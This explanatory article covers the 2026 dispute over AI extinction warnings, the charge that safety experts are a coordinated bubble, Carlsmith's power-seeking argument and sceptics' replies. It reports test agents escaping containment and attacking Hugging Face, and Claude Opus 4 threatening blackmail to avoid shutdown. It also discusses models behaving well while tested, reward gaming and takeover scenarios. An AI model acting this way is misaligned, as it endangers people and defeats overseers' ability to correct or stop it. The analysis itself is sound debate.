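# AI extinction warnings and the charge that AI safety experts are a coordinated bubble

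## What is being disputed

For more than a decade, a few researchers and philosophers have argued that artificial intelligence could one day kill everyone. Philip Ball's Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an early and influential statement of the case. The argument stayed mostly among specialists until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the AI company Anthropic and posted on X that the people building the technology believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Within a week, senators, television presenters and the President of the United States had joined the debate.

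Many of those who rejected the extinction warning also criticized the people giving it. They described AI safety experts as a coordinated bubble whose members plan their alarms together, listen mostly to each other, have learned little from the people who secure computers or certify aircraft, and exaggerate the danger. Other critics thought the experts were sincere but mistaken.

### The communities

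Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Many writers also use the term for a permanent loss of human control over AI, which people might survive. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. Because that outcome is loosely defined, two people who both say 10% may mean different events.

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. An engineer who stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice also works on safety in the ordinary sense, but may never think about extinction. Some members of the community work for non-profits, such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco or METR, which evaluates AI models. Others work inside the companies that build the models. Much of the money has come from donors in effective altruism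 (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good by evidence and calculation. The community most fears superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. The community's technical research includes alignment, the attempt to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend, and AI control, which restricts a system so that it does little harm even if alignment has failed.

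Computer security starts from an attacker rather than a future machine. Its routine, established practices are isolating systems, giving users and programs only the access they need, keeping logs and reporting incidents, none of which requires a theory of what the intruder wants.

Safety engineers who work on aircraft, reactors and similar systems first set a tolerable level of risk, then require evidence that the design stays within it. By that standard, talk of p(doom) looks strange. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares it to a Boeing safety chief telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, reports a related complaint from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety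 at OpenAI. She says people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete hazards, such as the use of AI in operating nuclear plants, need rigorous assessment.

Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) attacks a website during a test, though nobody told it to. An alignment researcher will ask how training produced a system that does this. A security engineer will ask why the test machine could reach the website. A safety engineer will ask what failure rate the company had declared acceptable before the test.

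The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject the extinction argument, also see a weakness in cybersecurity. They write in Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that the field has no culture of modelling catastrophic risk. Its economic approach keeps the expected losses from everyday attacks manageable, but markets price rare disasters badly, and the insurance market Lloyd's does not cover severe state-backed attacks. They concede that effective altruists are good at exposing this kind of gap.

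### From the 2023 statement to the "hoax" posts

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader of Meta had signed. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might open the discussion. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so people with very different views of the danger could sign it.

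According to NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke out of a supposedly secure environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. OpenAI and Anthropic announced break-outs by their models about a week apart, PBS reported, and both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

Coxon resigned on 8 September after about three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He was therefore not an AI safety researcher by trade. He wrote in a post that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He added that executives soften their language for the press and express fear in private. Fortune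 (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views by 10 September.

Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He said researchers see the hazard but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also held that private companies should not make such a decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but feared it would have to cut corners later. So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was objecting to the race itself, at least in Anthropic's case, rather than reporting a breach he had witnessed. He also told Axios that he had left two months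 before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His period runs to about 2036, several years past Coxon's, and Coxon had given no probability. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that concern generally rises with seniority, according to TechCentral.ie. Zeteo listed nine current and former AI researchers and executives, including Coxon and staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who had issued warnings about AI within 72 hours.

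Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September. He had already put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, as Axios noted. The same article cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a vaguer and possibly much milder outcome. All of these figures are estimates. The Next Web pointed out that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate of an unprecedented event, and that many serious researchers put the chance far lower, some of them at effectively zero.

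Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, answered within two days in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but he also defended Coxon against people who had misstated how long he worked at Anthropic or called him, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. Marcus drew a distinction that much of the coverage failed to make, arguing that Coxon was in a good position to report what his colleagues believe but had no special standing to judge whether they are right.

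On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown agents pursuing targets that nobody had set them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow if AI grew more powerful without the necessary guardrails. His remedy had three steps:

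- outside evaluators with the access of employees inside each leading company, which Anthropic promised to accept at once;
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries;
- coordination with authoritarian governments, so far as anyone can verify it.

The Anthropic co-founder called for pacing AI development but did not ask for a halt to training. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing and said his company had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk also backed the call.

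Donald Trump replied on 14 September with a series of posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His vice president, JD Vance, was more measured. The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a 'hoax'* reports that Vance found it odd that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them and said that it felt "a bit of a Trojan horse".

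The dispute continued through the autumn, and the sides became less clearly divided. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles, including audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He also noted that the White House, in an Accord on Super Intelligence, had advocated steps like his first one for the whole industry. Trump's administration therefore wanted outside scrutiny of the companies even though he had spoken of a "hoax".

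Coxon had moved the other way. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI that builds its own successors. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported his explanation that such systems could compress decades of research into months and lead to highly dangerous AI by the end of 2027. Ten days earlier, at Stanford University, he had called his OpenAI shares "blood money", admitted that he liked money and, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, said he was unsure whether he had been right to resign. He later promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

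On 2 December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the prominent AI safety commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called even the best practice at Anthropic "still woefully inadequate". People who fear extinction from AI evidently disagree about how to prevent it.

### Four claims in one charge

The word "hoax" covers different claims about the AI warnings. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, treated it as a claim about the size of the risk. He told reporters that Trump meant only that people will not all be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, has spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.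 According to the Free Press Journal, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, blamed effective altruism and accused its adherents of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. Security specialists have a separate complaint about how the companies ran their tests.

Put together, the charge of a coordinated bubble contains four claims:

1. The warnings are organised. Somebody plans, funds or times them.
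2. The group is closed. Objections from outside do not reach it or do not change its mind.
3. The group neglects established security practice.
4. The risk is overstated.

Any one of these can be true while the other three are false.

The 2023 statement was an openly organised warning. The Center for AI Safety, whose stated mission includes advocacy, gathered and verified the signatures and sent the statement to the press. But the signatories came from many fields, and they included Dawn Song, whom the press release calls the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that they are a closed group that knows nothing about security. Organising a warning also doesn't make it false. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in 2019 a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned in a report of a respiratory pathogen that could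 kill tens of millions, soon before COVID-19 appeared.

A group can be closed without having any worse fault. Suppose a small team inside an AI company studies unreleased models and discounts what outsiders say because commercial secrecy keeps them from seeing its results. Nobody coordinates the team's public remarks, its test machines are properly isolated, and its estimate of the danger happens to be right. This team is hypothetical, but the barrier to outsiders is real. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which suggests they don't already have it everywhere.

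The summer's break-outs could be evidence of neglect. If the companies failed to isolate their test machines, somebody ignored established practice, even if Coxon wrote his post alone and the staff concerned welcomed every critic. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also separates the question of whether there was an orchestrated campaign from whether the hacks came from uncontrollable technology or plain negligence. Poor containment would also make a dangerous system more dangerous, so a critic who presses the third claim hard gives some support to the people who are afraid. Any neglect may also not be the AI safety community's fault, since the staff who build a company's test machines need not belong to it.

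The claim of overstatement does not depend on the others. Hubinger's 10% could be a hundred times too high even if he reached it by himself, read his critics carefully, and ran his experiments on well-isolated machines. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of the warnings in general, which they call "sincere but simply wrong", and they complain that few people have considered this possibility.

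The four claims are logically separate, but evidence for one can make another more or less likely. A closed group is slow to find its own errors, so proof that the group is closed would be a reason to trust its estimates less. Coordination makes the number of people who agree less informative. Four of the nine people on Zeteo's list had worked at Anthropic, so agreement among the nine would be weaker evidence than agreement among nine strangers, even if nobody had arranged it. But whether the argument for extinction risk is sound depends on its premises, regardless of who repeats it or what shares they own.

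## The argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction

The argument has five premises. AI will eventually exceed humans at most intellectual work. Training does not reliably give it the aims its developers intend. Whatever its aims, such a system will usually have reason to gain power and stop people switching it off. It could defeat human attempts to correct it. Competition will lead developers to deploy it anyway.

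In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into steps that readers could accept or reject one at a time. His probability estimates are for existential catastrophe, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. This includes a permanent loss of human control, so they cover more than extinction. In his account, an AI might harm people without hating them, because they compete with it for resources or try to stop it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes Carlsmith's conclusion but treats his version of the argument as a leading one.

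### Machines that outperform people

Carlsmith begins with the limits of the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has cells that fire at most hundreds of times a second. Computers don't have these limits, and they already beat people at arithmetic and many games. He therefore thinks that human ability is far below the highest level possible.

His argument applies to AI systems that outdo the best humans at some of the work that brings power, such as research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion, even if they fall short of full superintelligence. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve.

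Some writers support the worry by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, who are cleverer but not stronger. Carlsmith calls this analogy suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

Progress could speed up if AI helps to make better AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) traces this idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better ones. The article found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Fourteen months later, Amodei wrote that the speed-up had begun. His claim calls for caution because he runs a company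 that sells such systems, though he was arguing for a slower pace.

This premise is empirical. Researchers can measure what AI systems do from year to year, but measurements of present systems cannot prove that progress will continue.

### Aims that training does not deliver

*Resources for Chapter 2*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes modern AIs as grown rather than crafted. Engineers choose a score, and a procedure called gradient descent changes the numbers inside the model in small steps to improve it. The model ends up with whatever aims happened to produce good scores, not aims that engineers wrote into it, and engineers cannot yet reliably identify those aims from the numbers.

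The reward an AI system is trained to maximise may not match what its designers want, a problem researchers call reward mis-specification. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an imaginary superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so it can run more trials.

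Even when the reward is well designed, an AI system can learn the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when it was later placed in an environment full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This evidence comes from very simple systems, a weakness that Thorstad emphasises.

Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment from ordinary incompetence. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent, whereas a misaligned system behaves skilfully in ways nobody wanted, like an employee who steals from the company.

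Testing may not reveal that an AI system aims to take power, because the system would have no reason to disclose that aim and some reason to behave well until people trusted it. To do this, it would have to know when it was being tested, and researchers can check whether a system has this awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists it among the preconditions of the argument.

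People inside the industry concede that the problem is unsolved. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), said he believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Researchers have observed that AI systems sometimes acquire unintended aims, but the claim that these errors will persist in far more capable systems and be large enough to matter is a judgement.

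### Why many aims favour power

Suppose a highly capable system has the task of making paper clips, an example that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. It would make fewer clips if people switched it off or changed its task, and more if it had more money, more computers and better technology. The same reasoning applies if the task is curing cancer or winning at chess.

Bostrom's general claim is that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence: agents with different ends converge on the same instruments. Carlsmith lists five of them:

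- staying in existence;
- keeping one's present objectives unchanged;
- becoming better at thinking;
- developing technology;
- acquiring resources.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to express the idea mathematically, defining power as the ability to reach valuable states later on. In a simple example, an agent can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the top-ranked outcome requires staying on three quarters of the time, and that share rises if staying on offers more outcomes. The example assumes that preferences are drawn at random, but a trained system's preferences are not.

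Carlsmith's own version is more guarded. It covers only systems that plan, understand power and already have some faulty objective. He argues that such a system should be expected, by default, to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. It might do so rarely, or only in situations that never arise.

AI systems have shown early signs of such behaviour. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The players learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding and finding. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's extramarital affair if he shut it down before it had finished its tasks, according to Brookings. Carlsmith's 2021 list of what power-seeking might look like includes breaking out of a contained environment and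 hacking. OpenAI's test agents did both in the Hugging Face attack, though poor isolation of the test machines may explain much of that case.

As Carlsmith says, power is useful for most purposes almost by definition. Whether AI systems seek power for that reason is an empirical question, and some have done so on a small scale. For the argument to hold, they must also pursue power to the point of catastrophe, which Thorstad disputes.

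### Losing the ability to correct it

Carlsmith thinks an AI that seeks power would resist efforts to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't fight back. He says such an AI might steal money or computing power, copy itself, get people to work for it by paying or deceiving them, and take over automated factories or weapons.

Soares is more specific about how people would die. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he imagines an AI that designs tiny machines, lets them spread until they are in every human bloodstream, and then kills everybody at once. He believes intelligence is the only scarce ingredient, because an AI with an internet connection could get money anonymously and hire people who never meet it to carry out the physical steps. Carlsmith replied that without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking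 ability, it becomes harder to explain how a sudden takeover would happen.

He also gives reasons to expect people to recover from early failures. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws, and a frightening accident might prompt an international ban. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and societies have largely refrained from cloning humans. The companies paused testing after the break-outs of 2026, which was a small example of the correction he had in mind.

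Correction could still fail if AI improves faster than institutions learn. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after deployment, until it had a good chance of succeeding. If it succeeded, people would get no second attempt. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with a failed spacecraft landing, which wastes hundreds of millions of dollars and a few years but can be tried again.

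The premise about regaining control depends on judgement more than the argument's other premises do. Past experience helps little, because nobody has tried to regain control from something more capable than people.

### The race between developers

According to Coxon, as reported by Fortune (2026), Anthropic has not stopped despite knowing all this because its staff believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they would, so they are "locked in a race to get there first."

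Safety work costs money and may make a product less capable. Carlsmith argued in 2021 that this puts careful developers at a disadvantage, so the least cautious would deploy risky systems first and the rest would feel pressure to follow. By November 2025 he was about to join Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought the only viable justification for trying was that someone else might build it anyway.

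Competition can push countries into a reckless race, but it doesn't make one inevitable. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an invented example of two rival countries. If country A builds superintelligence and B does not, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise A leads the world. If B builds it first, the chance is 60%, and otherwise B leads. In this example, if A expects B to rush, A should rush too.

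Now suppose that extinction risk falls to 10% if both go slowly, and that survivors then live under some mixture of the two orders. Let A value its own leadership at 1 and extinction at 0. If B holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to A, while holding back is worth 0.9 times the value A places on the mixed order. A should therefore hold back too if it values that order at more than about 0.56. Carlsmith's case resembles a stag hunt, where each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do so, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Cooperation breaks down if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side will rush regardless.

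The evidence from the autumn of 2026 was mixed. Companies were still racing, but Amodei and Altman said the industry needed to set a slower pace, and Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Outsiders can observe how companies behave under competition, but it is harder to know in advance whether rivals would keep to an agreement.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, which differ slightly from the five above. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

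| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI that plans and understands power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
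| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate comes to about 5%. Experience can settle the first two premises. Experiments bear on the third, but his 40% is largely a judgement about systems that did not exist when he made it. He expected testing to reveal many problems, and thought that training against visible power-seeking might help considerably. The fourth premise would be obvious if it came true, because it involves a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The fifth is a judgement about how societies would respond to an unprecedented emergency, and the sixth is a moral judgement about the value of a future that humans do not control.

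Changing just two of the numbers can change the total substantially. Someone who is now sure of the first two premises can set both to 100%, which raises the total to about 10%. Doubling the third and fifth to 80% raises it to about 21%, while halving them to 20% lowers it to 1.3%. The total therefore depends most on the premises with the least evidence. When Carlsmith tested low and high inputs, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

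He raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. In the November 2025 essay he put the probability that the technology would destroy "the entire future of the human species" in double digits, this time without giving a date. He had also listed reasons to distrust himself: very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

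Some people who think the risk is much higher object to the method. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single claim a very high probability, so each extra stage lowers the final estimate. Six premises at 90% each yield 53%, and ten yield 35%, even if the author was confident of every one. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier stages have happened, so a reader who pictures today's world, instead of one in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, will probably set the fifth figure too low. Catastrophe could also come by a route that skips a premise. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

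Carlsmith accepted that last point, calling his figure a lower bound and saying he would probably add a percentage point or two. He replied to the other two points that an argument with few stages can hide how many things have to go wrong together. The bias can also run the other way, because anyone who lists everything that must go right for humanity to survive and multiplies the probabilities will get a low chance of survival. He restated his argument with three premises, and also in positive terms, but he chose the numbers so that the versions agreed. The exercise could not show how large the bias was.

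Soares assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in the three-premise version, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was probably too low. Timing accounts for little of his disagreement with Carlsmith. If powerful planning systems arrive by 2070, Carlsmith's original figures imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe, and Soares's imply about 90%. The gap comes from different views of how hard alignment is and how people would cope with failure, and adjusting for the number of stages would not close it.

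### Near-certainty and modest probability

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appeared in September 2025. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Hiscott, 2025) puts its argument this way: "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it". Soares and Yudkowsky expect everyone to die as a result. Yudkowsky was already pessimistic on 1 April 2022, when he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

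MIRI says its research leadership would put the chance of extinction from advanced AI above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, argues that a sufficiently aggressive response can avert catastrophe and calls on governments to halt development of the technology.

Their confidence rests heavily on the claim about goals. *The Problem* argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and that most states of the world it might bring about would not support human life. The essay therefore calls it a fallacy to infer that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones just because we don't know what a superintelligence would do. The essay's argument is strong if training picks goals more or less blindly, but weaker to the extent that training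 pushes goals towards what developers want, even imperfectly.

Hinton and Hubinger, whose estimates start at about 10%, accept much of the same reasoning with far less confidence. Bengio warns that a generally intelligent system would form its own subgoals while pursuing the goals people set. He considers survival the most dangerous of these subgoals, according to Brookings. These arguments do not depend on catastrophe being the most likely outcome.

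The case for acting on a modest probability of extinction rests on the size of the loss. About eight billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million deaths in expectation, and a 1% chance to 80 million. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. But the size of the loss doesn't show which precautions would work or what drawbacks they would have, so anyone who proposes one has to argue for it separately.

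The near-certain version of the argument needs much more probable premises than the modest version. For five premises to have a combined probability of 90%, they must average about 98% each, given the ones before. For a combined 10%, an average of about 63% is enough. A critic can therefore defeat the near-certain version by raising serious doubt about one premise, but defeating the modest version requires showing that one premise is very unlikely or that several are rather doubtful.

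The two camps also disagree about how to address the public. The more moderate side, which the blog Astral Codex Ten calls the incrementalists, thinks a cautious message keeps it on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks people are tired of hedged statements and might act on a blunt one. According to the blog, both sides also believe what they are saying.

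## Why sceptics find the extinction argument weak

Sceptics' main objections are to different premises of the extinction argument, so answering one does not answer the others. Some critics doubt that AI will surpass people at everything that matters. Others grant that it might, but doubt that it could kill everyone. Critics also complain that the debate itself draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

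### Can designers control what they build?

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied the dispute using 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke each speaker's argument into premises, and a third merged their results. The models sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and added any that an argument needed but the speaker had left unstated.

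Speakers who argued about extinction were mostly either alarmed or dismissive. They disagreed mostly about causes rather than values, and above all about whether advanced AI will develop properties that its designers cannot anticipate.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks designers will stay in control of AI. In Truong and colleagues' reconstruction, he argues that human-level AI will arrive through gradual gains in memory, reasoning and planning, so people will have time to make it safe. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate and that designers can choose how a system behaves. He expects AI to become safe the way jet engines did, through decades of small improvements. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes instead that superintelligent AI poses risks that are probably catastrophic and that nobody can adequately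 control.

The jet engine comparison works as long as early failures are small and visible. But a misaligned AI might behave well during tests because it is being tested, which an engine never does, and decades of testing could then miss its worst fault. LeCun would have to reply that designers can rule out such behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

The study describes the disagreement but does not assess who is right. Its reliability is hard to gauge because any premise a model fills in is a guess about what the speaker meant, although all three models agreed at least 75% of the time on every task. Podcast guests are also an odd sample. Academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, and about 88% were men. Executives were somewhat less likely than academics to sound pessimistic, but the difference was only marginally significant.

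### Intelligence, knowledge and power

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that people who fear AI misunderstand intelligence. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that their discussions had become disconnected from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and the history of technology. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and set out his case on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026).

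Pinker's first objection is that the extinction argument treats intelligence as a single quantity, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever people to AI and ends in something that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He also thinks it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment.

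Alexander replied that his argument needs only a simple comparison: GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point they will surpass people. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions (a snake is long but not tall), even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

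Alexander also cited statistical evidence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise in a general factor called *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. He says that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found a single factor that explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, across tasks as different as grammar, trivia and programming.

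Models that do well on one test also do well on others, so a factor that summarises their scores is a good answer to the claim that nobody can rank AI systems by general ability. It is much weaker evidence about power, because none of those tests measures whether a model could seize a factory or hold on to a country. The extinction argument also requires that models could do such things.

Pinker's record of predictions also counts against him. He, Aaronson, Alexander, Gary Marcus and others argued by email in 2022. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus noticed that the models of the time could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and they did.

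Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary of the letter. But he could still be right about what intelligence can do, even though he misjudged the speed of progress.

His point about experiments is harder to answer. Suppose a biology project takes twelve months, nine of them spent waiting for cells to grow. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would still need slightly more than nine months. It could shorten the wait by running more experiments at once, or by choosing them so well that it needs fewer, but thinking faster would not make the cells grow faster. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, the writer Richard Hanania discussed with Pinker the related idea that intelligence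 may have diminishing returns, with each further gain achieving less than the one before.

The best reply is that some routes to power require few slow experiments. A program that breaks into computers can find out within seconds whether an attempt worked, and one that persuades people can practise on millions of conversations. Carlsmith's version of the argument relies on such abilities and does not assume omniscience. The objection is stronger against the scenario in which an AI invents tiny machines and kills everyone at once, because someone would have to build and test those machines in the physical world.

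Pinker also thinks that stories such as the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. People who tell these stories reply that an AI could seek power without any such desire if power helped with its task. The disagreement then depends on whether training reliably produces systems that refrain from taking power, which can't be settled by defining intelligence or listing things that would help an AI reach its goals.

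Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 20% and wants international agreements to slow its development. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, but he thinks the answer is careful safety engineering with independent oversight, not talk of doom. He returned to the distinction between AI safety and AI doom on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

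### Whether present methods will get there

LeCun also doubts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can lead to human-level intelligence. He says reaching that level would take advances in memory, reasoning, planning and the ability to model how the world works. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

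The results of 2026 give little support to predictions that AI progress would stall. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8, and Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gave that model 167. OpenAI also claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model, many with proofs that a computer can check, but The Next Web reported that OpenAI had warned the unchecked ones could contain errors.

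These results don't refute LeCun, because his claim was about the methods' eventual limits rather than next year's scores. Models get quick, clear feedback in mathematics and programming, but not in running a business or a laboratory. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off and that today's models are better than people at some things and worse at others. But he sees no good argument that progress will level off just below human ability, and he thinks models that keep improving will eventually surpass people even in the subjects where the models are weakest.

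The dispute may partly be about what counts as a language model. Companies now build agents that combine a language model with software tools and training by trial and error, so LeCun and his critics could see the same agent succeed and disagree about whether a language model had done it.

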